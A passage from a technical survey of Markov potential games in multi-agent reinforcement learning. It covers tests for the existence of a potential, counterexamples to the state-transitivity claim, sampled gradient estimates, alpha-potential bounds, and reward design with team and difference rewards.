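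Equal leftover terms across states don't guarantee this condition, although Leonardos and colleagues also describe it that way. The two-round prisoner's dilemma has the same leftovers in every state, but its returns have no potential. The derivatives have to match, and checking them involves the whole future under every policy, so it takes about as much work as testing the returns directly. The check is easy when every u_i is constant, a case that includes all games with identical rewards.

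Before deciding that the condition fails, we should try other versions of φ. We can add any number k(s) to the stage potential in state s if we subtract it from every agent's leftover there. This leaves the stage games unchanged, but it can remove any dependence on the state that all agents' leftovers share. It doesn't help in the two-state game, because A's leftover is 2 higher in state 0 while B's is 2 higher in state 1, and no choice of k removes both differences.

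*Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026) calls the potential assumption rigid, except when agents have identical interests, because it restricts transitions so much. Researchers have therefore looked for weaker conditions.

### The dispute over state transitivity

Mguni and colleagues proposed a condition on the rewards alone, which they call *state transitivity*. For a fixed joint action, changing the state must change every agent's reward by the same amount as it changes φ:

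r_i(s, a) − r_i(s′, a) = φ(s, a) − φ(s′, a).

If φ is also a potential for the rewards in each state, then r_i − φ is a function h_i(a_-i) of only the other agents' actions. Mguni and colleagues claimed that we can then find an equilibrium by solving a single decision problem with φ as the reward, whatever the transitions are. They based a learning algorithm on this claim.

The claim overlooks the other agents' reactions, because agent i can still change h_i by moving a state to which their policies respond.

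Fardno and Zahedi (2024), in *Beyond Theorems*, give a counterexample in which the state and both actions are numbers between 0 and 1:

r_1 = s − (s − a_2)² − 4/(2 − a_2), r_2 = s − (s − a_2)², next s = a_1.

Here φ equals r_2, and r_1 − φ = −4/(2 − a_2) depends only on agent 2's action, so the game satisfies both conditions. The objective in the single decision problem is to maximise the discounted sum of s − (s − a_2)². The only solution is for agent 1 to play a_1 = 1, which keeps the state high, and for agent 2 to match the state.

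This is not an equilibrium. If agent 2 matches the state, agent 1 receives s − 4/(2 − s) at each step. This reward falls as s rises, from −2 at s = 0 to −3 at s = 1, so agent 1's best reply is a_1 = 0. In the actual equilibrium that Fardno and Zahedi identify, agent 1 plays 0 and agent 2 matches the state.

Mguni and colleagues assume continuous states and actions, but the argument also works if s, a_1 and a_2 can only be 0 or 1. The table gives the returns for γ = 0.9 when play starts at s = 0.

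| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Return of agent 1 | Return of agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 1 | always 0 | −20 | 0 |
| always 1 | copies the state | −29 | 9 |
| always 0 | copies the state | −20 | 0 |
| always 0 | always 0 | −20 | 0 |

From the first row, agent 2 gains 9 by starting to copy the state, and agent 1 then gains 9 by switching to 0. Neither of the two moves back to the first row changes the payoff of the agent making it. The gains add up to 18, so this finite game lacks even an ordinal potential. The game is also a counterexample to Mguni's similar earlier claim for finite states.

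State transitivity does give a potential if policies can't react to the state. If agent 2 ignores the state in this game, agent 1 cannot affect −4/(2 − a_2), and the discounted sum of φ is a potential.

One of Mguni and colleagues' examples doesn't fit their definition. Several agents try to reach a destination without getting close to one another, and each agent's reward falls as its own distance from the destination grows. Moving agent 1 changes agent 1's distance penalty but not agent 2's, so their rewards change by different amounts. If each agent's policy depends only on its own position, the game can still have a potential, for the same reason as the moving crowd in the previous section. Success on such a task is therefore not evidence for the general claim.

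Mguni and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply or correction. In November 2026, Liu and colleagues still listed state transitivity as a known sufficient condition. They called it restrictive and hard to verify but did not mention the counterexample.

### When agents can't influence what others see

Recent results mostly require that no agent can influence the inputs to other agents' policies. They cover larger classes of games than the decoupled ones in the previous section, because they also allow agents to observe shared events outside their control or to observe their own states only partially.

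Brock, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinating Distributed Energy Resources with Nodal Pricing in Distribution Networks*, study households with batteries, electric cars and heat pumps. Each household sees the state of its own devices, its own fixed demand and the public wholesale price of electricity, but not its neighbours' devices.

The network operator charges each household the marginal cost of supplying it. Because the total cost is quadratic in the households' loads, the term involving both household 1's load and household 2's load is the same in both bills. This symmetry gives the rewards a potential. The wholesale price and the weather affect everyone, and the random shocks to different households can be correlated. These don't affect whether a potential exists, because no household can influence the price, the weather or another household's devices. The households' shared information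 works like the coin toss that both prisoners could see in an earlier example.

*Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* covers games in which each agent observes only its own state, and observes it with noise. The games have finitely many states, actions and steps, and their transitions are decoupled. The rewards must pass the test from the previous section that treats each agent's state as an additional action.

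Agent i cannot influence the other agents' observations either, so the expected sum of φ is an exact potential for the returns, even if each agent remembers its whole history. The prisoner's dilemma with memory had no potential because agents remembered what others had done, whereas here they remember only their own observations and actions.

The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so the paper replaces the game with an approximation in which each agent remembers only its last m observations and the actions in between. This works under filter stability, the assumption that the effect of old information on an agent's beliefs about the state shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every step. Equilibria of the approximate game are then approximate equilibria of the original, and the approximate game nearly has a potential.

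The paper's independent learning algorithm reaches an approximate equilibrium in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential. Its running time does not grow exponentially with the number of agents. In simulations of a shared radio channel and a cooperative grid world, longer memories brought the result closer to an equilibrium of the original game.

However, the paper also states that its conditions give a potential when policies read the states of all agents, and the 0–1 version of Fardno and Zahedi's game is a counterexample. The game's state belongs to agent 1 and responds only to agent 1's actions, and r_1 − φ depends only on agent 2's action. The game therefore meets the conditions, but it has no potential once agent 2 reads agent 1's state. The paper's learning algorithm avoids this problem because its agents read only their own observations.

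Liu and colleagues derive a similar condition for very large populations, such as drivers in a city, where one person has almost no effect on the whole. An individual's next state may depend on its own action and on how many others are in each state and taking each action. There are two requirements:

- The rewards must be symmetric, so that extra drivers on road 1 affect the reward on road 2 exactly as much as extra drivers on road 2 affect the reward on road 1.
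- A small change in the number of people taking any action must not, through its effect on everyone's transition probabilities, change the total number arriving in any state.

So crowding may send some people to a state more often, as long as it sends others there less often by the same amount. Liu and colleagues write that transport problems often meet the reward requirement but generally not the transition requirement. Games in which crowding changes a shared state can still come close to having a potential. *Markov α-Potential Games* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) bounds the mismatch for a class of congestion games.

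### An order for the checks

For a finite game, we can start with the cheapest checks and compute returns only if they don't settle the question.

1. Decide which policies the agents may use, and add everything those policies can read, including remembered actions, to the state.
2. Compare the rewards. If they are identical, or differ only by a constant for each agent, the game has a potential whatever the transitions and policies are.
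3. Check whether actions affect transitions. If they don't, test the payoff table of each state. The game has a potential from every starting state exactly when all the tables do.
4. If actions do affect transitions, check whether any agent can influence what another agent's policy reads. If none can, and each agent's actions move only its own part of the state, treat that part as an additional action and test the rewards again. A game that passes has a potential. A game that fails may still have one.
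5. If the question is still open, look for a counterexample. Pick two agents and two policies for each, calculate the returns for the four combinations, and add up the movers' gains around the loop. Any total other than zero proves that there is no potential. Include loops in which the two agents change their behaviour in different states, and use some randomised policies, because the stay-or-quit game in an earlier section fails only when agents randomise.
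6. If no loop gives a counterexample, use algebra. For fixed policies, the returns from all starting states solve a system of linear equations, in which each state's return is its expected reward plus γ times the expected return from the next state. Each return is therefore a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities. After using the fact that probabilities add up to one to remove the redundant ones, calculate the mixed derivatives of J_i − J_j for every pair of agents and every starting state. The game has a potential exactly when all of them are zero for all policies.

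A computer algebra system can do the last step for small games. For larger ones, we can evaluate the derivatives exactly at a few randomly chosen policies. If any value is nonzero, the game has no potential. If all the values are zero, the game very likely has one, because a ratio of polynomials that isn't zero everywhere is almost never zero at a random point.

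## Estimating the test from play and measuring how far a game fails it

When a game is too large for algebra, we can estimate its mixed derivatives from recorded play. The estimate requires each agent's rewards and the probabilities its policy gave to the actions it chose, but no model of the transitions. Because the estimate is noisy, it can show that a game has no potential but not that it has one. Most games in which actions change a shared state have no exact potential, so we also need to know how far a game is from having one. We can measure this in units of return, as the mismatch between the agents' returns and the shared function that fits them best.

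### Mixed derivatives from recorded episodes

An *episode* is one run of play from start to finish. Its probability is the product of the probability of the starting state, the probabilities of the transitions and the probabilities with which the policies chose their actions. Only agent i's own choice probabilities contain θ_i. The derivative of the logarithm of the episode's probability with respect to θ_i is therefore

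S_i = Σ_t ∇_{θ_i} log π_i(a_{i,t} | o_{i,t}),

where o_{i,t} is everything that agent i's policy reads at step t.

Let R_i be agent i's total discounted reward in the episode, so that J_i = E[R_i]. Changing the parameters doesn't change the reward total of a given episode, only how often that episode occurs. Differentiating J_i with respect to θ_j therefore multiplies each episode's contribution by S_j, which gives E[R_i S_j]. Differentiating again, with respect to θ_i, brings in a factor S_i in the same way. It would also add a term for the change in S_j, but S_j does not contain θ_i when the agents have separate parameters. So

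∂²J_i/∂θ_i∂θ_j = E[R_i S_i S_jᵀ],

and the corresponding derivative of J_j has R_j in place of R_i. The game passes the symmetry test if

E[(R_i − R_j) S_i S_jᵀ] = 0

for every pair of agents and at every θ.

This also holds when o_{j,t} includes agent i's earlier actions, because for a given episode the probability of agent j's choice still depends only on θ_j. If agents share a network, we have to compute S_i with respect to agent i's own copy of the weights.

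In the two-round prisoner's dilemma, the sampled test gives the same gap of 5 between the mixed derivatives as the algebra did. The derivatives are taken in p, agent 1's probability of cooperating in round 1, and u, agent 2's probability of cooperating in round 2 if agent 1 cooperated in round 1. The factor for p is 1/p if agent 1 cooperates in round 1 and −1/(1 − p) if it defects. The factor for u is 0 if agent 1 defects in round 1, because agent 2 then never uses u. If agent 1 cooperates, the factor for u is 1/u when agent 2 cooperates in round 2 and −1/(1 − u) when it defects. So only episodes in which agent 1 cooperates in round 1 contribute to the estimate. They make up a share p of all episodes, which cancels the factor 1/p.

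R_1 − R_2 is 5 × (agent 2's number of cooperations − agent 1's). The factor for u has mean zero and is correlated only with agent 2's choice in round 2, so the other actions contribute nothing to the expectation. Agent 2 cooperates in that round with probability u. When it does, its choice adds 5 to R_1 − R_2 and the factor is 1/u, so the expected product is u × 5 × 1/u = 5 for every choice of policies.

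If we cut off episodes of an endless game after T steps, we test only the T-step game. We can instead end each episode with probability 1 − γ after every step and add up the rewards without discounting, which gives the same average return as the discounted game.

### Noise and what an estimate can settle

The individual terms in the average vary much more than the average. With all probabilities in the two-round game at one half, a single episode contributes between −20 and 40, with a standard deviation of about 13. We need 700 episodes to reduce the standard error to 0.5.

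We can reduce the noise by leaving out products that average to zero. An action cannot affect earlier rewards, so we can multiply each step's reward difference only by the gradients accumulated up to that step:

Σ_t γ^t (r_{i,t} − r_{j,t}) S_{i,≤t} S_{j,≤t}ᵀ.

In the example, this removes the rewards from round 1 and reduces the number of episodes needed to 300. Subtracting a constant from R_i − R_j also leaves the expectation unchanged, because S_i S_jᵀ has mean zero for two different agents.

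The estimate can get much noisier as episodes get longer. S_i and S_j are each sums of T terms with mean zero, so their product typically grows in proportion to T, and the difference in total reward can too. The variance can then grow like T⁴, so doubling the episode length can require sixteen times as many episodes for the same accuracy. Nearly deterministic policies also make the estimate noisier. At p = 0.01, an episode in which agent 1 cooperates has a factor of 100.

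Ten agents form 45 pairs. If each agent has 10,000 parameters, every pair has a matrix of 100 million mixed derivatives. Instead of estimating them all, we can choose a random direction v_i for each agent's parameters and average (R_i − R_j)(v_i · S_i)(v_j · S_j), which gives one number per pair. If the true matrix has any nonzero entry, this number has a nonzero expectation for almost every choice of directions, although the expectation may be small compared with the noise. We can use the same episodes for all 45 pairs. At a 5 per cent significance level, about two of the 45 would look like failures by chance, so we need a stricter threshold.

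For large policy changes, the loop check from the previous section often needs less data, with returns estimated from play. It requires no gradients, so it also works for policies that don't randomise. In the two-round game, suppose agent 1 always defects in round 2, and agent 2 defects in round 1 and after a defection. If we switch p and u between 0 and 1, nothing is random, so one episode per combination gives a loop total of exactly 5.

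If an estimate is many standard errors from zero, the game has no potential for that policy class. An estimate close to zero is much weaker evidence that a potential exists, because the true gap could still be small but nonzero, and because we tested only the policies and directions we sampled. In an earlier example with two agents, the mixed derivatives were equal at w_1 = w_2 = 1/2, but the game had no potential.

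### Splitting the gradient field

The gap between mixed derivatives also indicates how learners will move. If g is the vector of all the agents' gradients, its Jacobian H is the matrix of derivatives of every component of g with respect to every parameter. Like any square matrix, H is the sum of a symmetric part, (H + Hᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric part, (H − Hᵀ)/2. The symmetry test requires the antisymmetric part to be zero at all parameter values.

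For two agents with one parameter each, the off-diagonal entries of the antisymmetric part of H are plus and minus half the gap between the two off-diagonal entries of H. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, both off-diagonal entries of H are −1, so H is symmetric. In matching pennies, they are 4 and −4 and the diagonal entries are zero, so H is antisymmetric.

David Balduzzi and colleagues introduced this split as a tool for machine learning in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (2018). They call a game *Hamiltonian* if its symmetric part is zero. In a Hamiltonian game, gradient learning keeps a quantity constant, as in matching pennies.

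Matching pennies is both a Hamiltonian game and a zero-sum game, but the two classes differ. One of the paper's examples is a zero-sum game with the potential x² − y². Player 1 chooses x to minimise x² + y², and player 2 chooses y to minimise −(x² + y²). All mixed derivatives are zero, so the best x doesn't depend on y. A game can therefore have a potential even when the players' rewards are directly opposed.

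The 2019 journal version by Letcher and colleagues uses the split to correct the learning rule. Their *symplectic gradient adjustment* adds a term that pulls against the rotation. When agents maximise returns, each step follows g − λAᵀg, where A is the antisymmetric part and λ is a small positive number. In matching pennies, with x and y again the distances of the two probabilities from one half, the rule becomes

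dx/dt = 4y − 16λx, dy/dt = −4x − 16λy.

The squared distance from equilibrium now shrinks at the rate 32λ(x² + y²) instead of staying constant. In a potential game, A is zero, so the adjustment changes nothing.

Letcher and colleagues prove that the adjusted rule converges to stable fixed points if it starts close enough and λ and the step size are small enough. In general, the sign of λ must also change with the learners' position, because the wrong sign can attract them to unstable points. They tested the rule mainly on generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake data and another tries to detect it. When the real data came from 16 clusters in the plane, ordinary simultaneous gradient descent failed completely, while the adjusted version converged quickly. The adjustment takes about as much computation as two extra rounds of backpropagation. But each agent's correction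 contains the other agents' gradients and derivatives of their returns, so the agents no longer learn separately.

The size of A is a poor measure of how badly a game fails the test, because it depends on the choice of parameters. If we replace p by a parameter a with p = 10a, every gap that involves agent 1 becomes ten times larger, although the game hasn't changed. A measure in units of return avoids this problem.

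### Splitting a payoff table

In 2011, Ozan Candogan, Ishai Menache, Asuman Ozdaglar and Pablo Parrilo similarly split every one-shot game with finitely many actions into the sum of a potential game, a *harmonic* game and a *nonstrategic* part, in which no player's action affects its own payoff. In a harmonic game, the gains from all possible switches by all players add up to zero at every outcome. Matching pennies is harmonic, because at every outcome one player would gain 2 by switching and the other would lose 2. Legacci and colleagues later proved that the continuous-time form of exponential weights repeatedly returns close to its starting point in every harmonic game.

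With two players and two actions each, we go around the four outcomes and add up the gain of the player who moves at each step. A quarter of the total is the harmonic part of each move, and the rest of each gain comes from a potential. In the loading-bay game, robot 1 earns 1 if it is at the bay when robot 2 sends a parcel, and robot 2 earns nothing. We start with robot 1 away and robot 2 not sending. Robot 1 gains 0 by driving to the bay, robot 2 gains 0 by sending, robot 1 loses 1 by leaving, and robot 2 gains 0 by stopping. The total is −1, so the harmonic part of each move is −1/4. Subtracting it from the gains leaves 1/4, 1/4, −3/4 and 1/4. These add up to zero, so they are the changes in a function whose values at the four outcomes, in the order visited, are 0, 1/4, 1/2 and −1/4.

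On every move, the change in this function differs from the moving robot's gain by exactly 1/4. No function can bring every mismatch below 1/4, because the four mismatches around the loop must add up to 1. The function is highest when robot 1 drives to the bay and robot 2 sends the parcel, which is an equilibrium.

### The smallest possible mismatch

The same idea works for Markov games. The error of a function Φ(s, θ) of the starting state and the policies is the largest difference between an agent's change in return and the change in Φ when that agent alone changes its policy, over all agents, starting states and policy changes. The smallest error that any Φ can achieve is α. Guo and colleagues call α the game's elasticity parameter in *Markov α-Potential Games*, which extends earlier work by Candogan and colleagues on one-shot games that are close to having a potential.

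Every game with finitely many states and actions has a finite α. If no reward exceeds r_max in size, no return exceeds r_max/(1 − γ) in size, so even a constant Φ is off by at most 2r_max/(1 − γ). Guo and colleagues also prove that some function achieves the minimum mismatch. They search only functions that share a bound on their size and a limit on how abruptly they can vary with the policies. These restrictions ensure that a sequence of better and better candidates converges to a function with the smallest possible mismatch. The family can still include the exact potential of any Markov potential game, because returns vary continuously with the policies.

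A joint policy that maximises such a Φ is an *α-equilibrium*, meaning that no agent can gain more than α by changing only its own policy. Any such change that gained an agent more than α would also raise Φ, which is impossible at a maximum. The same argument applies to any joint policy at which no single agent can raise Φ, even if another joint policy gives a higher Φ. For the guarantee to hold from every starting state, this condition must hold from every starting state.

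Loops give a lower bound on α. Around any closed path on which one agent moves at a time, the changes in Φ add up to zero. If the movers' gains add up to G over m moves, at least one mover's gain differs from the change in Φ by |G|/m or more, so α is at least |G|/m. After allowing for sampling error, we can use the same loop to refute a potential and to bound the failure from below.

For the games in earlier sections, α is easy to calculate. The table compares α with the largest change in return that any agent can cause alone.

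| Game | Smallest α | Largest change one agent can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, one round | 0 | 2 |
| Loading bay | 0.25 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, two rounds | 2.5 | 7 |
| Matching pennies | 2 | 2 |
| Competing over the next state, γ = 0.9 | 18 | 18 |

A constant function achieves the number in the last column, so α is informative only if it is much smaller. In matching pennies, the four gains of 2 around the loop show that α is at least 2, which is also the most a player can gain. Every policy in that game is therefore a 2-equilibrium, and knowing α tells us nothing. The same happens in the two-state game, where A wants to be in state 0 and B in state 1. If their choices in state 1 always match, play that reaches state 1 stays there, and each of the four moves around the loop in state 0 gains the mover 18.

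In the two-round prisoner's dilemma, the mismatch depends on which Φ we choose. The sum of the two one-round potentials is off by up to 5, because agent 1's choice in round 1 can change agent 2's probability of cooperating in round 2, which we called Q, from 0 to 1. Adding 2.5Q to that sum splits the mismatch equally between the agents and reduces it to 2.5, the smallest possible value. This minimum follows from a loop of four moves in which agent 1 switches its round 1 choice and agent 2 switches between cooperating in round 2 only after cooperation and cooperating only after defection. The gains to the agents making the moves total 10 around the loop, while the changes in any Φ total zero, so at least one move must be off by 2.5 or more.

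The better Φ also has better maximisers. At its maximum both agents defect, except that agent 2 cooperates in round 2. Agent 2 could gain 1 by defecting there too. The plain sum of one-round potentials is highest when both agents always defect, but it doesn't determine u, the response to a cooperation that never happens. If u = 1, agent 1 could gain 3 by cooperating in round 1. These gains are below the guaranteed limits of 2.5 and 5 respectively.

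### Computing a bound

To find α exactly, we would have to search over all functions of all policies. Guo and colleagues make this manageable by considering only functions of the form

Φ(s, θ) = E[ Σ_t γ^t φ(s_t, a_t) ],

the discounted sum of some per-step reward φ. Φ − J_i is then the discounted sum of φ − r_i. For fixed policies, this is a weighted sum of the entries in the table of φ − r_i, and the weights are the expected discounted numbers of times that play visits each state and action. The unknowns are the finitely many entries of φ and one number y. The task is to minimise y, subject to the condition that no change of policy by one agent gives a mismatch above y.

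The objective and the conditions are linear in the finitely many unknowns, but there are infinitely many conditions, one for every starting state, agent and combination of policies. This makes the problem a *semi-infinite linear programme*. Its optimal value is an upper bound on α, because the best Φ may not be a discounted sum. A joint policy that is optimal for the reward φ is an approximate equilibrium from every starting state, with an error no larger than that bound.

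A sampling algorithm solves the programme. At each step it draws two random sets of policies and checks the conditions they give. If the mismatch exceeds y, it adjusts φ to reduce the mismatch and raises y. Otherwise it lowers y slightly. The penalty for violations grows over time. With suitable step sizes, the algorithm converges to the solution with probability 1, but after a finite run y can be too low if the algorithm hasn't yet sampled the worst policies.

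In the paper's congestion game, for example, eight players repeatedly choose among four facilities. Each player at A, B, C or D earns 1, 2, 4 or 6 times the number of players there. A facility becomes congested if more than four players use it, which lowers everyone's reward there by 100, and it recovers only when at most two use it. With φ fixed at the stage potential, the estimate of α fell to 0, and the paper suggests that the game may be a Markov potential game.

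A loop of policy changes shows that it isn't. Let four players always use D and two always use C. Player 1 uses D with probability p as long as no facility is congested, and otherwise A. Player 2 uses B, except that it uses D with probability u when D is congested. If player 1 uses D even once, five players congest it, and the four regular users keep it congested forever. Player 2 then earns 30 − 100 = −70 a step at D, compared with 2 at B. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, changing u from 0 to 1 lowers player 2's return by about 7,100. Changing u has no effect if player 1 never uses D, and it never affects player 1's return. The gains around the loop add up to about 7,100, so α is at least about 1,800.

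Random policies probably miss this case because eight players who choose at random rarely crowd into one facility. Searching directly for the worst deviation would be more reliable. With the other agents' policies fixed, agent i's largest mismatch is the difference between the highest and lowest discounted sums of φ − r_i that it can achieve. Finding these two sums means solving two ordinary single-agent problems, each of which has a deterministic optimal policy.

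### Congestion games and near-teams

For two kinds of games, Guo and colleagues derive bounds without a numerical search. The first kind is Markov congestion games, where every stage game is a congestion game and the transitions depend on how many players use each resource. The bound is

α ≤ 2ζγ|S||E| Ψ_max / (N(1 − γ)).

|S| and |E| are the numbers of states and resources, N is the number of players, and Ψ_max is the largest discounted sum of the stage potentials, divided by N. ζ measures how sharply the transition probabilities change with the share of players on each resource.

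The bound shrinks as N grows if ζ and Ψ_max stay the same. A constant ζ is plausible when one driver among thousands barely changes the chance of a traffic jam. But if a resource becomes congested at a sharp threshold, one player's move can change a probability from 0 to 1. That move changes two of the shares by 1/N each, so ζ must be at least N/2, and N cancels out of the bound. For the eight-player game, the bound is more than 6,000 times Ψ_max, far more than any return could change.

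The second kind is perturbed team games, where each agent's reward is a common reward plus a private term of size at most δ. Guo and colleagues prove that α ≤ 2δ/(1 − γ)², but a simpler argument gives a tighter bound. Let Φ be the discounted sum of the common reward. Then J_i − Φ is the discounted sum of agent i's private terms, which lies between −δ/(1 − γ) and δ/(1 − γ), so a change of policy can alter it by at most 2δ/(1 − γ). With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 20, while the published one is 2,000. If the common reward lies between 0 and 1, the common return is at most 100, so only the tighter bound is informative. Guo and colleagues also found that their numerical estimates of α grew much more slowly with γ than their bound does.

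In their main experiment with such a game, 16 players vote on whether to carry out a project. Everyone receives 1 if at least half approve. Each player also gets a private reward for approving when excitement about the project is high and disapproving when it is low, and a small penalty for approving. With the perturbation parameter set to 0.1, the private reward ranges from 0.06 to 1 across players, so for one player it is as large as the common reward. After training, almost all players approved when excitement was high, and at least half did when it was low. In the congestion game, two players moved to a congested facility, D, to let it recover, and four used C, the next best facility. Both outcomes are sensible, but neither shows that α is small.

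### Games in continuous time

In *An α-potential game framework for N-player dynamic games*, Guo and colleagues use the line integral from the section on equivalent forms of the condition to handle continuous states and actions. For each agent, the differences between mixed derivatives can be summed over the other agents. If the symmetry test fails, the mismatch of the function the integral produces is at most four times the largest such sum. The sampled test estimates the same differences for one set of policies at a time, so it cannot give the largest sum over all policies, which we would need to bound α.

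The bound is also loose. In matching pennies, with each strategy written as a distance from one half, it gives 8, although α is 2. It is more useful for showing what makes α small. Suppose each agent i is penalized by q_ij times the squared distance between itself and agent j. The mixed derivatives of the two agents' penalties in x_i and x_j are −2q_ij and −2q_ji, so only the difference between the two weights affects the bound. If the weights are equal, the pair adds nothing to the bound, however large the weights are. Guo and colleagues analyze such a game on a network whose links have different weights, and express α in terms of the weights and the number of players.

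The agents minimise costs, so Φ still has to be minimised. The integral in Φ averages over scaled-down versions of the policies, from r = 0 to r = 1, but the agents choose only one set of policies, so this is not a standard control problem. If r is treated as a random number that the agents never observe, the quantity to control becomes the probability distribution of the state given the noise they do observe. The resulting equation has infinitely many dimensions, but in linear-quadratic games it reduces to a system of ordinary differential equations.

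### Learning with an approximate potential

If α is positive, separate gradient steps may not always raise Φ. Each agent's step can be off by α, and when all N agents move at once, the errors can add up to about N²α per step. For agents that follow their own gradients, Guo and colleagues bound the largest gain any agent could still make, averaged over time. Part of the bound disappears as training continues, but a part proportional to √(N³α) remains.

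This remaining part is usually too large to be useful. It contains a factor 1/(1 − γ)³, which is a million when γ = 0.99. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return exceeds 100, so the bound is uninformative unless α is below about 10⁻⁸, even ignoring all other factors. The paper describes its bounds as loose, and the gains measured in its experiments were much smaller. It also proposes an algorithm that changes one player's policy in one state at a time, choosing the change that gives the largest improvement. This algorithm's bound grows more slowly with the number of players, but a central coordinator has to pick the player.

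α limits the total mismatch, not its slope. A function can stay within α of an agent's return and still have a very different gradient, if it oscillates in small, steep waves. Maheshwari, Wu and Sastry (2024), in *Convergence of Decentralized Actor-Critic Algorithm in General-sum Markov Games*, therefore use a stricter condition. The mismatch may be at most κ times the size of the agent's policy change, so small changes allow only small errors. The gradients of Φ and J_i then agree to within κ. Every finite game has such a function for a large enough κ, and α is at most κ√(2|S|).

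Maheshwari and colleagues' agents learn without access to the other agents' policies or rewards. Each agent keeps a running estimate of the value of its actions, and more slowly shifts its policy towards the action with the highest current estimate. With a small probability it acts at random to explore. Maheshwari and colleagues prove that Φ keeps rising as long as some agent could gain more than a limit Z(κ + λ) by changing its policy, where λ allows for exploration. The policies eventually reach a region where Φ is at least as high as its lowest value among the approximate equilibria within that limit.

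The region can contain policies that are far from equilibrium. In the game where two agents earn 10 for going left together and 5 for going right together, both going right is an equilibrium with Φ = 5. If both go left with probability 0.75, they earn about 5.9, which puts them in the region, but either agent could raise the common payoff to 7.5 by always going left. A further theorem shows that learning ends near a single equilibrium if there are only finitely many equilibria and κ and λ are small enough. Z is also large. With four agents, four states and γ = 0.99, it is more than 1,100, so even κ = 0.1 allows an agent a gain of more than 110.

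In their experiment, four travellers repeatedly choose between two roads that can become unsafe when more than two people use them. Each traveller is trained on the group's total reward plus its own reward multiplied by a weight. In the mildest setting, where the weights ranged from 2.5 to 10, the gains a traveller could make by deviating after training were close to zero. These gains grew with the weights and with the amount of exploration. The authors infer that κ is very small in the mildest setting. However, even there each traveller's own reward counts for more than the group's total, and learners can reach an equilibrium in a game that has no near-potential, as they do in the two-round prisoner's dilemma.

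Learning may not need a potential that fits everywhere. In *NePPO*, Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues (2026) look for a function that fits only near its own maximum. They start with a candidate Φ and train all agents as a team to maximise it. They then train each agent in turn to maximise its own return, with the other agents' policies held fixed, and add its gain in return to the loss in Φ. If this sum is at most α for every agent, no agent can gain more than α by changing its policy alone, so the team's policies are an α-equilibrium. The algorithm changes the candidate slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, repeats the procedure for both, and moves towards the one with the smaller sum.

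In a small test game with two players, the algorithm chose among weighted averages of the two returns. Any weight above 0.6 on player 1's return leads to the game's equilibrium, and the algorithm settled on about 0.75. MAPPO, a standard method for training teams, weights both returns equally and ended at a pair of actions that is not an equilibrium.

The larger test was a simulated chase in which some agents collect food while others, guided by a leader, try to catch them. Kalanther and colleagues measured how much the agent with the most to gain could still improve its return if it were the only agent to retrain.

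| Method | What each agent maximises | Largest remaining gain |
|---|---|---|
| NePPO | a learned shared function | 17.26 |
| IPPO | its own reward | 23.90 |
| MAPPO | the sum of all rewards | 51.78 |

These results come from a single environment. Each number also depends on how well the retrained agent learned, so the true gains could be larger. The numbers don't measure how close the game is to having a potential, because the sum that NePPO minimises can be zero in any game with an equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, a constant Φ gives a sum of zero if the team training ends with both players tossing fair coins.

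## Setting rewards so that a game passes

A designer who writes the rewards can ensure that a potential exists by choosing a function Φ and giving each agent Φ plus a term that the agent's own policy cannot affect. These choices influence how noisy learning is, how much the designer has to compute, and how far the new rewards depart from what the agents' owners want.

| Each agent's reward | Function that separate learners climb | Main cost |
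|---|---|---|
| The team's value | The team's value | Noise from the other agents |
| The team's value minus its value with the agent's action replaced by a default | The team's value | An extra evaluation per agent, and more in Markov games |
| Own costs plus a penalty shared by each pair | All own costs, plus each pair's penalty once | Both agents in a pair must give their conflict equal weight |
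| A potential computed from the original payoff table | That potential | The whole table, and possibly very different payoffs |

### Team rewards

If all agents receive the same reward, their common return is a potential whatever the transitions and policies are. In the prisoner's dilemma, we can give each agent the sum of both payoffs as its reward, which is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does. Each agent then gets a higher reward by cooperating whatever the other does, so learning ends at mutual cooperation.

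Giving every agent the same reward makes it a noisy measure of each agent's own effect. Suppose each of 100 agents independently helps with a task with probability one half, and every agent's reward is the number of helpers. One agent's choice changes this reward by 1, but the other 99 agents' choices make it vary with a standard deviation of about 5. The agent needs about 400 rounds to estimate its own effect with a standard error of 0.5.

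### Difference rewards

Let G(a) be the team's value when the agents take the joint action a. A *difference reward* pays agent i

D_i(a) = G(a) − G(c_i, a_-i),

where c_i is a default action, such as doing nothing. The second term does not contain agent i's action. When agent i alone switches, D_i therefore changes by exactly as much as G, so G is a potential for any choice of default. If the default in the example is not to help, each agent receives 1 for helping and 0 otherwise, without any noise from the others.

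David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer introduced the idea in 1999 as the "Wonderful Life" utility. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* compares it with a plain team reward. According to *Multi-agent learning using Fictitious Play and Extended Kalman Filter* (2013), Arslan and colleagues later used it to turn distributed optimisation tasks into potential games.

A potential does not guarantee a good outcome, because it can differ from the total value the agents produce. *Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) studies resources that produce a value of x·e^(−x/c) when x agents use them, which is highest at x = c. Suppose ten agents choose between two beaches with c = 5, and each agent receives the value its own beach produces. This is a congestion game, so it has a potential. But it is an equilibrium for all ten agents to choose the same beach, because each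 receives 1.35 there and would receive only 0.82 alone on the other. The beaches then produce 1.35 in total, compared with 3.68 if five agents use each.

With difference rewards and staying at home as the default, an agent on the crowded beach receives 1.35 − 1.49, or about −0.13. It would receive 0.82 on the empty beach, so it moves. Further moves raise the total until each beach has five agents.

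*Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) points out that to calculate the second term, the designer has to know the reward function or have a simulator that can return to the same situation. The default can also be hard to choose. One alternative is to subtract the average of G over the actions that agent i's current policy might take. The expected reward is then always zero, so an agent cannot learn by maximising it as a return. The average works only as a baseline, which the learner treats as fixed when it calculates the policy gradient.

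### Difference rewards in Markov games

The obvious extension to Markov games is to give each agent a difference reward at every step. The subtracted term then depends on the state and the other agents' actions, both of which the agent's own earlier actions may have influenced.

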